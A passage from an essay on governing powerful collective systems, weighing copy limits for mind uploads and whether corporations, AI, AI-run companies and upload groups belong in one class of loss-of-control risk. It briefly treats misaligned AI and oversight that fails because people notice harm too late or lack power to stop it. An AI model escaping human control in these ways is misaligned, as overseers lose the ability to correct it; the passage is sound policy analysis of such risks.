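Limiting the number of copies may be the best remedy for upload groups, because it can prevent dangerous groups from forming, so that no one has to be deleted later. Someone allowed to run only one copy of herself can't staff an army with copies. Uploads might object that other people can have as many children as they like. The comparison has some force, but children take about twenty years to grow up and may well disagree with their parents. The limit would have to apply in every country, or countries that ignored it could outgrow the rest.

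Enforcement is the hardest part of limiting copies of uploads. If inspectors find a thousand illegal copies and the copies have rights, the government can't simply delete them, so a group could break the limit first and then demand protection for its new members. The government could punish whoever made the copies, but all thousand may remember deciding to do it. Inspectors could delete the extra copies of an AI that feels nothing. A limit on copies would hardly apply to corporations, and governments restrict their growth by blocking mergers instead.

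### One class or several

The best argument for treating these systems as a single class is that control over them fails in the same ways, because people notice the harm too late or lack the power to stop it. The East India Company's directors and OpenAI both found out afterwards what had been done in their name. A government threatened by a superorganism might know what was happening and still be too weak to act. The checklist in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* applies to all of these.

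Treating them together also makes it harder to overlook a system that is changing from one kind into another. A bank that hands its decisions to software one department at a time is still legally the same bank. If one regulator dealt with corporations and another with AI, each might think the bank was the other's responsibility.

Sienicki and Sienicki, who write only about AI, argue for several classes of risk. In their view, misaligned AI, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition need not have the same causes or safeguards. These dangers can interact, but protection against one may not reduce the others. A shared checklist doesn't overcome this objection to a single class, because the same checks can apply to dangers that need different safeguards.

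The case for several classes of risk is stronger than the case for one, because the remedies differ so much. But the classes don't simply separate organisations from machines. A cyborg hardly needs a separate class, since the law can treat her like anyone else with a powerful tool. An AI-run company is mainly an AI problem, though the company's money both makes the AI more capable and gives a court something to seize. Corporations and states are both made of people, but they need different remedies because a court can close a corporation but not a state.

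Upload groups are the strongest candidate for a separate class of risk. They would be nearly as easy to copy as AI, but their members might have the rights of people, so deleting or retraining them could be a crime. Prisons and elections would also work badly for people who could quickly make many copies of themselves.
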